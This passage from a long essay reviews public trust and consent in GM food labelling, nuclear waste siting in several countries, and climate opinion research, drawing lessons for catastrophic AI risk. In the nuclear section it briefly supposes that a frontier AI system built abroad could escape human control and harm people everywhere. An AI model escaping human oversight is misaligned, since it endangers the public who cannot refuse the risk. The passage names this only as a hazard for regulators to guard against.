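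In March 2004 ministers turned down GM beet and oilseed rape because field trials had shown harm to farmland wildlife. They approved one variety of GM maize with conditions, but its owner, Bayer, soon withdrew it. Rowe and colleagues found no clear input from the public debate in the resulting policy, and many participants had suspected at the time that they would have little influence. Michael Meacher, who was environment minister until June 2003, later told the Open University that the government "didn't actually want too many people getting into this debate". He was by then a critic of the government, but the debate's modest budget of £500,000 is consistent with his claim. A committee of MPs called the debate "an opportunity missed", according to GMWatch's *Government face GM debate criticism* (2003).

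The debate did some things well. Participants enjoyed the large meetings and generally thought the organisers ran them fairly. *Perceptions and Public Policy* (Pidgeon, 2004) reports that 77% of people in the representative survey said debates of this kind would be useful for other new developments in science and technology. Choosing participants by lot would have dealt with the bias among volunteers, but ministers would still not have had to explain what they did with the result.

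### A label in Vermont

American scientific organisations, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, opposed compulsory labels on GM food, and a common worry was that shoppers would read a label as a warning. Vermont nevertheless required packages to carry a plain statement such as "produced using genetic engineering" from 1 July 2016. A federal law replaced Vermont's within weeks, but many labels stayed on the shelves for months.

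Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, compared 7,871 survey responses from Vermont and the rest of the country, before and after the labels appeared. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 was the most opposed, Vermont's average fell from 3.85 to 3.62, while the average elsewhere rose from 3.23 to 3.27. Kolodinsky and Lusk attribute the 0.28-point difference between these changes to the labels.

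Their headline figure is a 19% fall in opposition, compared with about 8% on the simpler calculation. It comes from a model that allows Vermont and the rest of the country to follow separate trends over time, which raises the estimate to 0.59 of a point. Both percentages measure the fall in the average opposition score, not the share of opponents who changed their minds.

The two surveys also used different questions. People in Vermont said by telephone whether they supported or opposed GM food, whereas people in the national survey said online how worried they were about it as a health hazard. Kolodinsky and Lusk argue that this difference cancels out because each survey used the same question before and after the labels, but that is true only if events would have changed the answers to both questions in the same way. Opposition in Vermont was also unusually high in March 2016, just before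 the labels. By March 2017 it was 3.72, hardly below the 3.74 of March 2014. The study is therefore better evidence that labels did not alarm people than that they reduced opposition.

That is still useful, because opponents of labelling had predicted alarm. It is less clear why attitudes might have improved. Kolodinsky and Lusk suggest that a label may give people a sense of control, which other research links to lower perceived risk. Wallheimer, writing for Purdue University, reported another explanation from Lusk, that shoppers saw the label on brands they already trusted and decided the ingredients must be all right. Either way, the label showed people which products contained GM ingredients and let them choose, without teaching them any genetics. They had neither the information nor the choice with the mixed soya.

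### What the opposition cost

Many scientists think this history is too kind to the opponents. In 2015 the House of Commons science committee called for regulators to judge crops by their traits, regardless of the technique used to produce them. Innogen's *New House of Commons Report on GM Crops* (2015) quotes the committee's chairman, Andrew Miller, as saying that European opposition rested on "values and politics, not science", and that GM crops posed no more risk than equivalent conventional ones. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Science and Technology Select Committee report*, Paul Nurse, then president of the Royal Society, complained of "myths and misinformation" among legislators as well as the public.

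They are right about safety. A 2016 review by the US National Academies of Sciences found no evidence that the GM foods on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. In 2003 it was reasonable to say that nobody knew the long-term health effects, but that doubt is much weaker now that people have eaten these foods for decades.

Miller's remark about values is less persuasive. Whether a few companies should control the seed supply is a question of values and politics, and proof that the food is safe does not settle it. The critics' better argument is about who lost out. Europeans who avoided GM food had plenty else to eat, so they lost little by refusing it, but the institutions that had denied shoppers the choice they wanted over soya ended up denying one to farmers and researchers. Miller said that EU rules let countries opposed to GM crops block their use elsewhere and had driven research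 out of the EU. The German company BASF, for instance, moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to the United States in 2012, citing a lack of acceptance in Europe.

### Gene-edited crops in 2026

Gene editing, which alters an organism's DNA at a chosen point, often without adding DNA from another species, has revived the question of labels. The EU's highest court ruled in 2018 that the rules for GM organisms also cover gene-edited ones. In England, a 2023 law that took full effect for plants in November 2025 lets breeders use a lighter approval process if traditional breeding could have produced the same change. Scotland and Wales have kept the older rules.

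In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU member states agreed to exempt plants with limited edits from most GM requirements. The exemption will start two years after the new law enters into force, so the older rules still apply in 2026. Seed suppliers will have to label exempt varieties, but food manufacturers will not, so shoppers won't be able to tell from the packet whether a loaf contains gene-edited wheat. England doesn't require a label on the food either, though it keeps a public register of approved plants.

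## What turned nuclear waste from a question of safety into one of consent?

Shoppers who distrust GM food can avoid it if it is labelled, but people who distrust a nuclear waste repository near their home can avoid it only by moving. A repository is a set of tunnels several hundred metres down in stable rock, where engineers permanently seal spent fuel (the used uranium from reactors). Most specialists have long thought this safe. The physicist Harold Lewis wrote in 1990 that it was "embarrassingly easy to solve the technical problems" but impossible to solve the political ones. For years governments treated the political problem as a misunderstanding about safety. Several then abandoned that approach and began asking communities whether they were willing to host a repository.

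### Yucca Mountain

In 1982 the US Congress told the Department of Energy to compare possible sites around the country. By 1986 the department had shortlisted sites in Nevada, Texas and Washington state, and all three governors sued. On 22 December 1987 Congress ordered the department to study only Yucca Mountain, a ridge of volcanic ash about 100 miles from Las Vegas. Nevada had no nuclear power station, so the waste would come from other states, and critics named the law the "Screw Nevada Bill". Nevada could object to the final decision, but a simple majority in each house of Congress could overrule it. The law also offered the state $10 million a year, rising to $20 million once waste arrived, if it gave up its right to object.

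*Perceived Risk, Trust, and the Politics of Nuclear Waste* (Slovic, Flynn and Layman, 1991) reports that in a telephone survey of Nevadans in autumn 1989, 69.4% said they would vote against the repository and 14.4% would vote for it. Almost three-quarters wanted the state to keep fighting it even if that meant turning down federal benefits. By March 1991, the share who would vote against it had risen to 80.2%.

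The researchers had also asked 3,334 people, in Nevada and elsewhere, for the first thoughts that came to mind about an underground repository. Of the 10,000 answers, 539 were "dangerous" and 306 were "death", while 37 were "safe". Slovic and colleagues attribute the dread to the atomic bomb, and to decades of leaks at weapons plants run by the same Department of Energy that was promising to look after the waste. But word associations can't establish the cause, because someone who opposed the repository on the grounds that Congress had imposed it might also have answered "dangerous".

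The nuclear industry tried to change Nevadans' minds with advertising. Stauber and Rampton (1995) are critics of the public relations business, but their *Nevada Bets against Nuclear Waste* quotes the nuclear industry's own documents. From October 1991 the American Nuclear Energy Council, a lobbying group, ran television advertisements presented by a popular former sportscaster. One showed a train ramming a truck to prove that a waste cask would survive the crash. The campaign plan called the advertisements "air cover" and proposed hiring local reporters to give their colleagues the industry's side.

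Three weeks into the campaign, the industry's pollsters surveyed people who had seen the advertisements. Fewer than 15% said they had become more supportive of the repository, and 32% said they had become less supportive. Then a utility executive leaked the plan. The council's vice-president had testified on television that the campaign's only purpose was "to inform and educate the public", and newspapers printed this beside the plan's passages about reporters. Two Las Vegas disc jockeys parodied each new advertisement, a restaurant boasted that its tomatoes had survived the same tests as the casks, and the council dropped the campaign.

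*Institutional Trust, Information, and Risk Perceptions* (Mushkatel and Pijawka, 1992) surveyed 701 people in the Las Vegas area the following summer. Among those who had seen or heard the advertisements, 3.3% said they now trusted the government more to build the repository, almost 41% trusted it less, and about 60% had not changed. (These add up to 104%, so at least one figure is slightly wrong.) Nevada's nuclear waste office commissioned the survey while the state government was fighting the repository, but the industry's own poll points the same way.

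The advertisements may not have created many new opponents. People were reporting how their own views had changed, and someone who had always opposed the repository could say "less supportive" just to express disgust. In the industry's poll, 73.8% would have voted against the repository, almost the same as before the campaign. In 1994 the figure was 69%, according to the anti-nuclear newsletter WISE News Communique (1994). The campaign seems to have reduced trust in the industry and the government without changing many votes. Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1993), in *The Nevada Initiative*, blame the campaign's managers for misunderstanding what the dispute was about and for covertly manipulating opinion, but above all for trying to reassure people who already distrusted them.

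Nevadans also worried about safety. On 29 June 1992, in the middle of Mushkatel and Pijawka's interviews, an earthquake of magnitude 5.6 struck about 12 miles from Yucca Mountain. Before the quake, 33% of respondents gave the repository the highest possible score for danger to health and safety. Afterwards 38.5% did, and 50.9% did when the question mentioned the earthquake.

When respondents to the same survey were asked what might restore trust in the Department of Energy, the most common answer was that nothing would (a quarter of answers), followed by honesty about the risks (19%) and more openness (17%). About 63% said their trust would improve at least somewhat if the state or the public had more control over the project, and about as many said the same of better access to the department's science and decisions. Few liked the idea of handing the project to a different agency. Respondents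 were guessing how they would feel, but their answers suggest that they wanted some control over the institution and did not much mind which institution it was.

In 2002 Nevada's governor formally objected to the repository, and Congress overruled him. The Obama administration abandoned the project in 2010, when Harry Reid of Nevada led the Senate. The United States now has about 95,000 metric tons of spent fuel and no permanent place for it, according to Joule Post's *Finland Licensed the World's First Deep Geological Repository in October 2026* (2026). Slovic and colleagues had advised in 1991 that postponement might be the only politically workable choice, and in practice the government has postponed.

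### Is trust easier to lose than to gain?

Slovic and colleagues explained why the Department of Energy could not regain trust by reorganising. They used the example of a bookkeeper who embezzles money once and can do little to repair the damage with a hundred honest days afterwards. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), Slovic called this the *asymmetry principle*, meaning that trust is easier to destroy than to create. One reason he gave is that bad events are more visible than good ones, which often consist of nothing going wrong, and carry more weight when people notice them. People also tend to find the bearers of bad news more credible. And distrust reinforces itself, because people avoid an institution they distrust and so miss evidence that might change their minds.

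Slovic's evidence came from 103 college students, who imagined living near a large nuclear power plant and rated how much each of 45 possible news events would raise or lower their trust in its managers. According to his *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (1998), they judged each event on its own. Bad news, such as falsified records, had large effects on trust, while good news, such as a year without problems, had small ones. The one striking exception among the good news was an advisory board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal authority to shut the plant down.

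The comparison is not quite fair, since falsifying records is a dramatic and specific act, while people already expect a year without problems. Pairing each bad event with an equally dramatic good one might have produced a smaller gap. The students also rated events one at a time, so the study did not measure the combined effect of twenty uneventful years, which is the main kind of good news a nuclear plant can produce.

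Later research found that people's existing views also matter. In *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), Cvetkovich and colleagues found in two surveys, about nuclear power and the food supply, that people's reactions depended on their existing trust as well as on whether the news was good or bad. Those who already trust an institution tend to go on trusting it. Poortinga and Pidgeon reported in 2004 that Britons' existing views of GM food likewise affected how much weight they gave to good and bad news. So the asymmetry is probably real for an institution that people are unsure about, but long-standing trust is less fragile than the bookkeeper example implies, and long-standing distrust, such as Nevada's, is equally durable.

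### Paying people to accept it

An economist might say that the Nevadans just wanted a better offer. In 1993 Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee tested whether money would win people over in Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village that the authorities were considering for a repository for less radioactive waste. They asked residents whether they would accept the repository, then asked them again, adding that the Swiss parliament would pay every resident a yearly sum, which ranged from about $2,200 to $6,500.

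When payment was offered, acceptance fell from 50.8% to 24.6% among 305 residents. In a second survey, of 206 people in other communities, it fell from 41.0% to 27.4%, as Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) recounts from the published paper. A larger payment won no more acceptance than a smaller one. When the interviewers raised the offer to people who had refused, only one accepted, so the others were probably not bargaining.

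Frey and Oberholzer-Gee's explanation is *motivation crowding-out*. Before money is mentioned, residents can accept the repository as citizens doing their share of a necessary job. Once payment is offered, accepting means trading their safety for money, and many people who would have accepted out of duty refuse to do that. The two economists also asked respondents about a rival explanation, that people took the money as a sign that the repository was more dangerous than they had thought, but only about 6% saw such a connection.

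Schnedler and Vanberg (2014) cite a review in which this kind of inference could explain only about a third of economic experiments on payment. They point out that a child paid to pick up objects already knows how hard the job is. But a villager does not know how dangerous a repository is, so the inference deserves more weight as an explanation here than in most of those experiments. People may also draw it unknowingly, or not want to admit it to an interviewer.

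Another limit of the study, which retellings tend to omit, is that its questions were hypothetical. When a real proposal with payments to the community came before Wolfenschiessen in 1994, the village voted in favour. Voters in the surrounding canton rejected the project in 1995 and again in 2002. In South Korea in 2005, four cities voted on the same day, competing for a repository for less-radioactive waste and the 300 billion won that came with it. Gyeongju won with 89.5% in favour. Money therefore doesn't always repel people. It may matter whether the community negotiates the payment or merely receives an offer, and whether the money goes to the town or to each resident.

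Swiss officials and companies seem to have drawn something like this conclusion. *Settlements and compensation*, by the industry association swissnuclear, describes the payments it now plans as recognition of a region's "contribution to a task for society as a whole" and leaves the amount to negotiation. *Proposed deep repository for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance* reports a 2023 survey by the polling firm gfs.bern in which 71% of Swiss people approved of rewarding the host region as long as the reward was not excessive, though most of them would not be living there.

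Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues (1990) found in *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada* that people's willingness to accept the repository depended on how serious they thought the risk to future generations was and whether they trusted the Department of Energy. Compensation did not significantly reduce opposition.

### The places that agreed

Finland has come furthest. In 1983 its government set a target of choosing a site by 2000. A 1987 law gave the host municipality a veto that neither the government nor parliament could override. Posiva, a company owned by the nuclear utilities, investigated four places and in 1999 proposed Olkiluoto, an island in the municipality of Eurajoki where reactors had been running for about twenty years. Eurajoki's council had opposed a repository in the 1980s, but in January 2000 it voted in favour by 20 to 7.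 Parliament ratified the decision the next year by 159 to 3.

Finnish law also forbids the import of nuclear waste, so Eurajoki was agreeing to take only Finland's waste, much of which was already on the island. The regulator STUK's own experts and outside specialists have spent more than 250 person-years checking the project since 2000, according to Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026). On 22 October 2026, 22 years after construction began, the government granted an operating licence, as eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026) reports. No fuel is underground yet. Posiva must first complete its tests and STUK must approve them, according to EconoTimes' *Finland Grants First Operating License for Permanent Spent-Fuel Site* (2026). Joule Post expects disposal to begin in the first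 half of 2027.

Protesters obstructed test drilling by Sweden's waste company, SKB, in the 1980s, so in the 1990s it invited municipalities to volunteer. Two in the far north, Storuman and Malå, allowed studies but then voted no in local referendums, and SKB left both. It was more successful in municipalities that already had nuclear plants. In 2009 it chose Forsmark, in Östhammar, over Oskarshamn, mainly because the rock was drier. Before the choice, the two municipalities had negotiated a package worth up to two billion kronor, and because three-quarters would go to whichever did not get the repository, the money was hard to mistake for a bribe.

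Swedish municipalities have a veto too, although the government can override it in exceptional circumstances. Sweden's nuclear waste fund also gave environmental groups money to examine SKB's case for the repository. In 2018 a court declined to endorse the plan until SKB answered doubts about whether the copper canisters would corrode. Östhammar's council consented in 2020, the government approved the repository in 2022, and SKB broke ground in January 2025.

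Canada turned to seeking consent after a review panel concluded in 1998 that the plan for deep disposal was technically adequate as a concept but lacked broad public support. In 2010 the Nuclear Waste Management Organization, which the country's nuclear companies fund, invited communities to come forward, and 22 did. In November 2024 it chose a site in north-western Ontario after the nearby town of Ignace and the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation had both said they were willing to host it. Ignace will receive about C$170 million over the life of the project. Another First Nation, Eagle Lake, went to court, arguing that the organization had wrongly refused to treat it as a host. The repository still needs federal licences, and the plan is to open it in the 2040s.

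Britain's attempt to build a repository began in Cumbria, near the fells where the sheep restrictions were still in force. Nirex, the waste company at the time, wanted to dig an underground laboratory near Sellafield as a first step. The county council refused permission. In March 1997 the environment secretary, John Gummer, who had offered his daughter the burger seven years earlier, upheld the refusal, partly because of doubts about the geology and Nirex's science.

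The government then set up an independent Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM), which spent three years consulting the public and specialists. In 2006 it recommended deep disposal, the method Nirex had favoured, but only in a community that volunteered and could withdraw. Two borough councils in Cumbria took part and voted in January 2013 to continue. The county council, which also had to agree, voted no, ending the process. A new search began in 2018, with payments of up to £1 million a year for communities that join the talks, and more once drilling starts. In 2025 Lincolnshire County Council pulled out, leaving two search areas, both in Cumbria. Flüeler (2024), in *Lessons from national approaches*, calls the international search "a long uphill struggle". Britain has been searching for more than forty years and still has no site.

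### Which of these things did the work?

| Place | Could it refuse? | Nuclear site nearby? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain, Nevada | Only until Congress overruled it | Weapons test site | No repository |
| Eurajoki, Finland | Yes | Power plant | Licence in 2026 |
| Östhammar, Sweden | Yes, with rare exceptions | Power plant | Under construction |
| Storuman and Malå, Sweden | Yes, in practice | None | Refusal |
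| Ignace and Wabigoon Lake, Canada | Yes | None | Site chosen in 2024 |
| Cumbria, England, 2013 | Yes | Sellafield | Refusal by the county |

Familiarity with nuclear plants helps explain why communities in Finland and Sweden consented. Residents had neighbours who worked at the plant, could judge its managers over decades, and received much of their local tax revenue from it. But Ignace agreed to host a repository without having a plant. Nevadans also lived near a nuclear site, the test site next to Yucca Mountain, but the government had exploded hundreds of bombs there. Mushkatel and Pijawka report that people who thought the test site was dangerous tended to think the repository would be too. People seem to go by the record of the nuclear site they already know, as the Cumbrian farmers did.

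Every success involved money, but so did the failures. Time was necessary, since no country went from first proposal to consent in under a decade, but it was not sufficient, since Britain and the United States have spent as long as Finland. The role of dialogue is harder to assess. Sweden and Canada put a lot of effort into it, but Finnish social scientists have said the hearings in Eurajoki had little influence on the plan. Finns trust their authorities more than people in most countries do, which may have made up for the limited dialogue.

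The veto is the strongest candidate for an explanation, though it does not guarantee agreement. A company that knows residents can refuse has to find out what they object to, and has to keep behaving well after the first vote. Residents can let it drill test holes without fearing that they have already agreed to take the waste. The veto probably also made assurances of safety easier to believe, because people could act on their doubts if they turned out to be right. Slovic's students had reacted in the same way to the board that could close the plant.

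Switzerland, however, has continued its search for a site without a cantonal veto. A new nuclear law removed that veto after the canton of Nidwalden refused for a second time. In 2022 the Swiss waste company proposed a site north of Zurich, and it applied for a licence two years later. Residents take part through regional conferences, and Emmenegger (2026) describes how a panel of lay people in one candidate region became involved in evaluating the technical case for safety. Swiss voters can still demand a national referendum on the licence, so the power to refuse now rests with the country as a whole. Nobody knows yet whether the people who live above the site will regard that as consent. In any case, half a dozen countries are too few to separate the effect of a veto from that of good rock, rich municipalities and competent regulators.

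### A risk that nobody can refuse

Nuclear waste is unusually well suited to decisions by consent. The danger is mostly local, so it is fairly clear whom to ask, although Eagle Lake and Cumbria show that people will argue about how far "local" extends. A community can also refuse without creating an urgent problem, because the fuel can stay in steel and concrete casks, which American regulators considered safe for a century or more, while the company looks for another site.

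Communities can refuse nuclear waste or be compensated for it, but neither option works for catastrophic AI risk. A town can refuse a data centre, but its residents remain exposed to systems that frontier labs train elsewhere. A whole country could ban the most capable systems on its territory and still suffer if one built abroad escaped human control. Compensation fails because the risk falls on everyone, not on a single community such as Oskarshamn, and no payment makes up for extinction.

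The nearest substitute is a body with the power to stop a project on the public's behalf, as STUK could have done in Finland by finding the repository unsafe. A legislature or regulator able to block the release of an AI system would give citizens some of what Nevadans asked for. It would still be weaker than Eurajoki's vote, because citizens who lost the argument would bear the risk anyway, as would people in countries whose governments had no say.

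## Why did climate warnings persuade some people and not others?

Most specialists thought that GM food and nuclear repositories were safe, and much of the public didn't believe them. With climate change, it was scientists who raised the alarm and part of the public that discounted it. This makes climate change the closest of the three cases to catastrophic AI risk.

The deficit model looks more plausible for climate change than it did for GM food. Carbon dioxide is invisible, much of the harm is decades away, and the evidence is statistical, so someone who struggles with science and numbers might easily underestimate the danger. If this difficulty were the main problem, people who are good at science and numbers would worry most.

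### Do people who understand more science worry more?

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, asked a representative sample of 1,540 American adults to rate, from 0 to 10, how much risk climate change posed to human health, safety or prosperity. The participants also took a science quiz and answered fourteen maths problems. People with higher scores worried slightly less about climate change. The correlation with concern was −0.05 for the science quiz and −0.09 for the maths problems.

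Kahan and colleagues also measured people's values on two scales. One measured how far people favoured a society of fixed ranks over an equal one, and the other how far they thought individuals should look after themselves without interference. People in the top half of both scales (hierarchical individualists) rated the risk from climate change at 3.15 on average, while people in the bottom half of both (egalitarian communitarians) rated it at 7.4. Higher scores in science and maths went with slightly more concern among the egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and slightly less among the hierarchical individualists (−0.12). The gap between the two groups was therefore widest among people with the highest scores. Kahan and colleagues found the same pattern for nuclear power.

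Their explanation is that a person's opinion on climate change has no effect on the climate but may greatly affect their friendships. An Oklahoma oil refinery worker who worries about warming could lose friends over it, and so could a Boston English professor who calls it a hoax. Each has good reason to agree with the people around them, and people who are good with evidence are better at finding arguments for the view their friends hold. Agreeing with friends benefits each person but harms everyone if it stops a country from acting on a real danger.

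This study does not prove that science education divides the public, though people often retell it that way. The gap of more than four points between the two groups is large, but it was only slightly wider among people with higher quiz scores. Among the individualists, a correlation of −0.12 means that scores were associated with less than 2% of the variation in concern. The quiz also covered topics such as electrons and antibiotics, so it could not show what happens when people learn about the climate. *Is ideologically motivated reasoning rational?*, from Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project, acknowledges that the study was observational.

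Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, used American surveys from 2006 and 2010 to compare the views of liberals and conservatives on six topics. Those with more education or scientific knowledge were further apart on stem cell research, the Big Bang, human evolution and climate change, but not on nanotechnology or GM food. Americans argued about GM food, but neither party had made it a cause. So knowledge seems to go with polarisation only where a party or a church has already taken a side.

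The climate result is the least certain of the six. Only 141 people answered all the necessary questions, and the survey asked them to assume that climate change was happening and then say how much it bothered them, which is an odd question for someone who doubts it. Drummond and Fischhoff also point out two alternatives to Kahan's explanation. Education may raise people's confidence faster than their knowledge, which would make their opinions more extreme. Or educated people may be better at knowing what their party thinks.

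### Objections to Kahan's explanation

Researchers who tested the explanation directly have mostly failed to confirm it. Kahan and others gave people a table of results from a gun control study, which took some arithmetic to read correctly, and asked what it showed. Numerate people did better than others when the right answer suited their politics, but lost this advantage when it didn't. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, repeated the experiment with 2,355 Americans, twice the original number, on gun control and four other divisive topics. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their side, but numerate people did better whichever side it suited.

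Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023) ran experiments on climate change, which was not among the five topics. In *Reasoning about climate change*, they asked Americans to judge real arguments for and against the claim that human activity is warming the planet. Randomly chosen participants had to memorise a pattern of dots first and answer within 28 seconds, which left them little capacity to think. The others could take their time. If Kahan is right, thinking more should have pushed Republicans and Democrats further apart.

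Time to think pushed people towards what they already believed about the climate, whichever party they supported. Given that time, Republicans who accepted human-caused warming agreed less with arguments against it, while Republicans who rejected it agreed more. It made no difference to how people judged arguments for human-caused warming, perhaps because they had heard them before. Bago and colleagues think this is consistent with people honestly weighing a new claim against their existing beliefs, which is usually sensible. They infer that accurate information could shift those beliefs in the long run.

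That is only slightly more hopeful than Kahan's account, because thinking harder still took the doubters further from the scientific evidence. Bago and colleagues also accept that party loyalty may have shaped people's beliefs before the experiment began, through the news they follow. The idea that people reason towards their party's position remains influential, but the specific claim that clever people do this more is in doubt. In *Motivated Reasoning and Political Polarization in Opinions about Extreme Weather*, Bayes, Druckman and Molden still hold that such reasoning creates and sustains the division over climate.

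### How the parties came to disagree

In the 1980s and early 1990s, most Americans had heard little about climate change, and Republicans and Democrats held similar views, according to Stecuła, Cook and colleagues (2025) in *Understanding the Political and Psychological Roots of Climate Misinformation*. By the mid-2000s, Republicans were far more likely to reject the scientists' conclusions. Ideology partly explains this shift. Belief in free markets is among the best predictors of climate denial, presumably because most remedies involve government intervention. But Republicans already believed in free markets in 1990, and they are now less supportive of carbon taxes than Democrats are, even though these taxes work through the market.

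Concern has also changed too quickly for ideology to explain. The share of Americans who worried "a great deal" about global warming rose from 26% in 2004 to 41% in 2007, then fell to 28% by 2010, according to Gallup figures cited by The Journalist's Resource. *Shifting public opinion on climate change* (Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins, 2012) tried to explain these swings by combining 74 surveys into a quarterly index of concern from 2002 to 2010 and comparing it with extreme weather, scientific information, media coverage, campaigning and political leaders' statements.

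*Partisan Battles and Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change* (Brulle and Jenkins, 2012) summarises the results. Droughts, floods and hurricanes had no detectable effect on public concern about climate change. Nor did routine scientific papers, though major reports and articles in popular science magazines had a slight one. Media coverage raised concern, while war and recession lowered it. Statements by politicians mattered most. *An Inconvenient Truth*, the 2006 film by the former Democratic vice-president Al Gore, raised concern for about a year, but in 2007 Republicans began to question the danger loudly and concern fell. The data covered nine years, or only 36 quarters, which is not much for separating so many influences. The ranking is therefore less certain than it sounds, but the weak effect of scientific information fits the rest of the evidence.

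There are two main accounts of who divided the public. In the first, *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway blame an organised campaign. A few prominent physicists with strong anti-socialist views questioned climate science, and think tanks and fossil fuel companies spread their claims. Journalists who wanted to seem balanced then gave the physicists as much space as the climatologists. Stecuła and colleagues cite an analysis of 91 such organisations with a combined income of just over $900 million a year, though that income funded all their work, not only their work on climate.

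In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) put more weight on the Democrats' role. They assembled nearly 200 polls going back to 1986 and used software to measure what the news had reported. Scepticism, including among Republicans, rose and fell with messages from party leaders, especially Democrats. They also ran an experiment on 3,000 Americans to test whether such messages can cause scepticism, and took the results as support. They argue that Republican voters heard about climate change mainly from politicians they disliked, such as Gore, and reacted against the message. This is a pure form of backlash, because the message was accurate and voters rejected it because of the messenger. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*, they say there is "relatively little evidence" that the misinformation campaign directly reached or influenced the public in a meaningful way.

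A lobby can influence voters indirectly by persuading politicians, who then persuade the voters. An unpopular messenger can't fully explain the rejection of climate science either, since left-wing politicians press for climate action in many countries where the right never turned against the science. Stecuła and colleagues report that opinion splits along party lines mainly where the economy depends heavily on fossil fuels, as in the United States, Australia and Brazil. Germany's mainstream parties all accepted the science, although the far-right AfD has since broken that consensus. This pattern suggests that industry did influence opinion. Stecuła, who co-wrote both works, now treats corporate campaigns and party cues as parts of one process.

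Party cues may also explain what Kahan found, even if numerate people are no better than others at rationalising their views. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, reports that conservatives who follow the news closely are more sceptical about climate change than other conservatives, but that following the news makes no difference to their views on evolution. People who do well on science quizzes probably also tend to follow politics, so they are more likely to have heard what their side thinks.

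Different messengers might have persuaded more people. In experiments, both Republicans and Democrats supported a climate policy more when researchers told them that their own party had proposed it. But Republican messengers were hard to find. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, advocated a carbon tax and lost his party's primary in 2010. Staying silent would not have been a good option for Democrats either, because news coverage of climate change raised public concern. Warnings about AI could face the same problem if one party adopts them before the other does.

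### Telling people that scientists agree

At least 97% of published climate research that takes a position attributes warming to human activity, but the public thinks scientists are more divided than that. In recent surveys of six European countries, the average estimate of scientific agreement ranged from 65% in the United Kingdom to 71% in Ireland. Many communicators therefore see the agreement as the fact most worth teaching. They call it a *gateway belief* because they expect people who learn of it to become more convinced that warming is real, then more worried, and then more willing to support action.

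Researchers have tested many times what happens when people are told about the scientific consensus on climate change. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) reports that a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) found that this message raises people's estimates of the consensus by 0.56 standard deviations. Two meta-analyses found that it moves their own beliefs and worry by only 0.09 to 0.12 standard deviations. One of these two, which also covered other kinds of climate message, found no effect on support for public action.

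Most of these experiments took place in the United States, so Većkalov and colleagues ran their own with 10,527 people in 27 countries. Some read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening, and others read an unrelated message. The last column of the table shows where a typical reader of the consensus message would rank among 100 people who had not seen it. If the message had no effect, the typical reader would rank 50th.

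| Outcome | Effect in standard deviations | Rank among 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientists' agreement | 0.47 | 68th |
| Own beliefs about climate change | 0.06 to 0.10 | 52nd to 54th |
| Worry | 0.05, possibly zero | 52nd |
| Support for public action | No direct effect | – |

The message persuaded people that climate scientists agree, but it did little to change their own views on climate change. A stronger version, which added that 88% of surveyed climate experts consider climate change a crisis, did no better. Većkalov and colleagues recruited volunteers online, two-thirds of them with degrees, so the results may not hold for whole populations.

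However, the message did not backfire. It did more to correct the estimates of right-leaning people and those with low trust in climate scientists, who had underestimated the scientific agreement most. This is evidence against the more pessimistic readings of Kahan, which imply that a plain fact should have hardened these people's opposition. It is also consistent with Wood and Porter's experiments on corrections. Even if the effect is small, the message may be worth including because it takes up only a sentence.

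Outside the laboratory, people also hear the other side. *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* describes an experiment in which people saw the consensus message together with a real petition claiming that scientists disagree. The petition cancelled most of the message's benefit, but warning people beforehand that they might meet such misinformation preserved up to two-thirds of it. Nobody can honestly send a consensus message about catastrophic AI risk, because the specialists have not reached a consensus.

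### How a frightening message is supposed to work

Campaigners often try to frighten people. Psychologists have studied fear appeals since the 1950s, mostly in health campaigns. The best-known theory is Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, published in 1992, which describes two judgements that a person makes one after the other.

Suppose a council sends a householder a leaflet about flooding. The householder first appraises the threat by asking how bad a flood would be and whether it could happen to this house. If a flood seems minor or unlikely, the householder throws the leaflet away. If it seems both serious and likely, the householder becomes afraid and appraises efficacy by asking whether a flood barrier would work and whether they could afford one and fit it.

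The response depends on the second judgement. A householder who thinks the barrier would work and that they can install it tries to control the danger by buying one. A householder who sees no workable defence is still afraid, but tries to control the fear instead. This may mean avoiding the subject, deciding that the council exaggerates, or resenting the council as manipulative. Witte's theory predicts that more fear produces more action when perceived efficacy is high and more avoidance when it is low.

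Climate change is a hard case for such appeals. Most people can cycle to work and may be confident of that, but they know their cycling won't cool the planet. Only collective action would make a difference, so a person has to believe that millions of others will take part. Opponents of climate policy have exploited this doubt. Stecuła and colleagues report that between 2000 and 2020 contrarian arguments shifted from denying the science towards claiming that the solutions won't work. In Witte's terms, this is an attack on efficacy, and it can succeed even with people who accept that the threat is real.

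### Do frightening messages work?

On average, messages that try to frighten people do persuade them. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 127 articles covering more than 27,000 people. Compared with a milder message or none, fear appeals moved people's attitudes, intentions or behaviour 0.29 of a standard deviation closer to what the message recommended. The effect was about 0.43 when the message also told people that they could carry out the recommended action or that it would work, and about 0.21 when it said neither. Tannenbaum and colleagues identified no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

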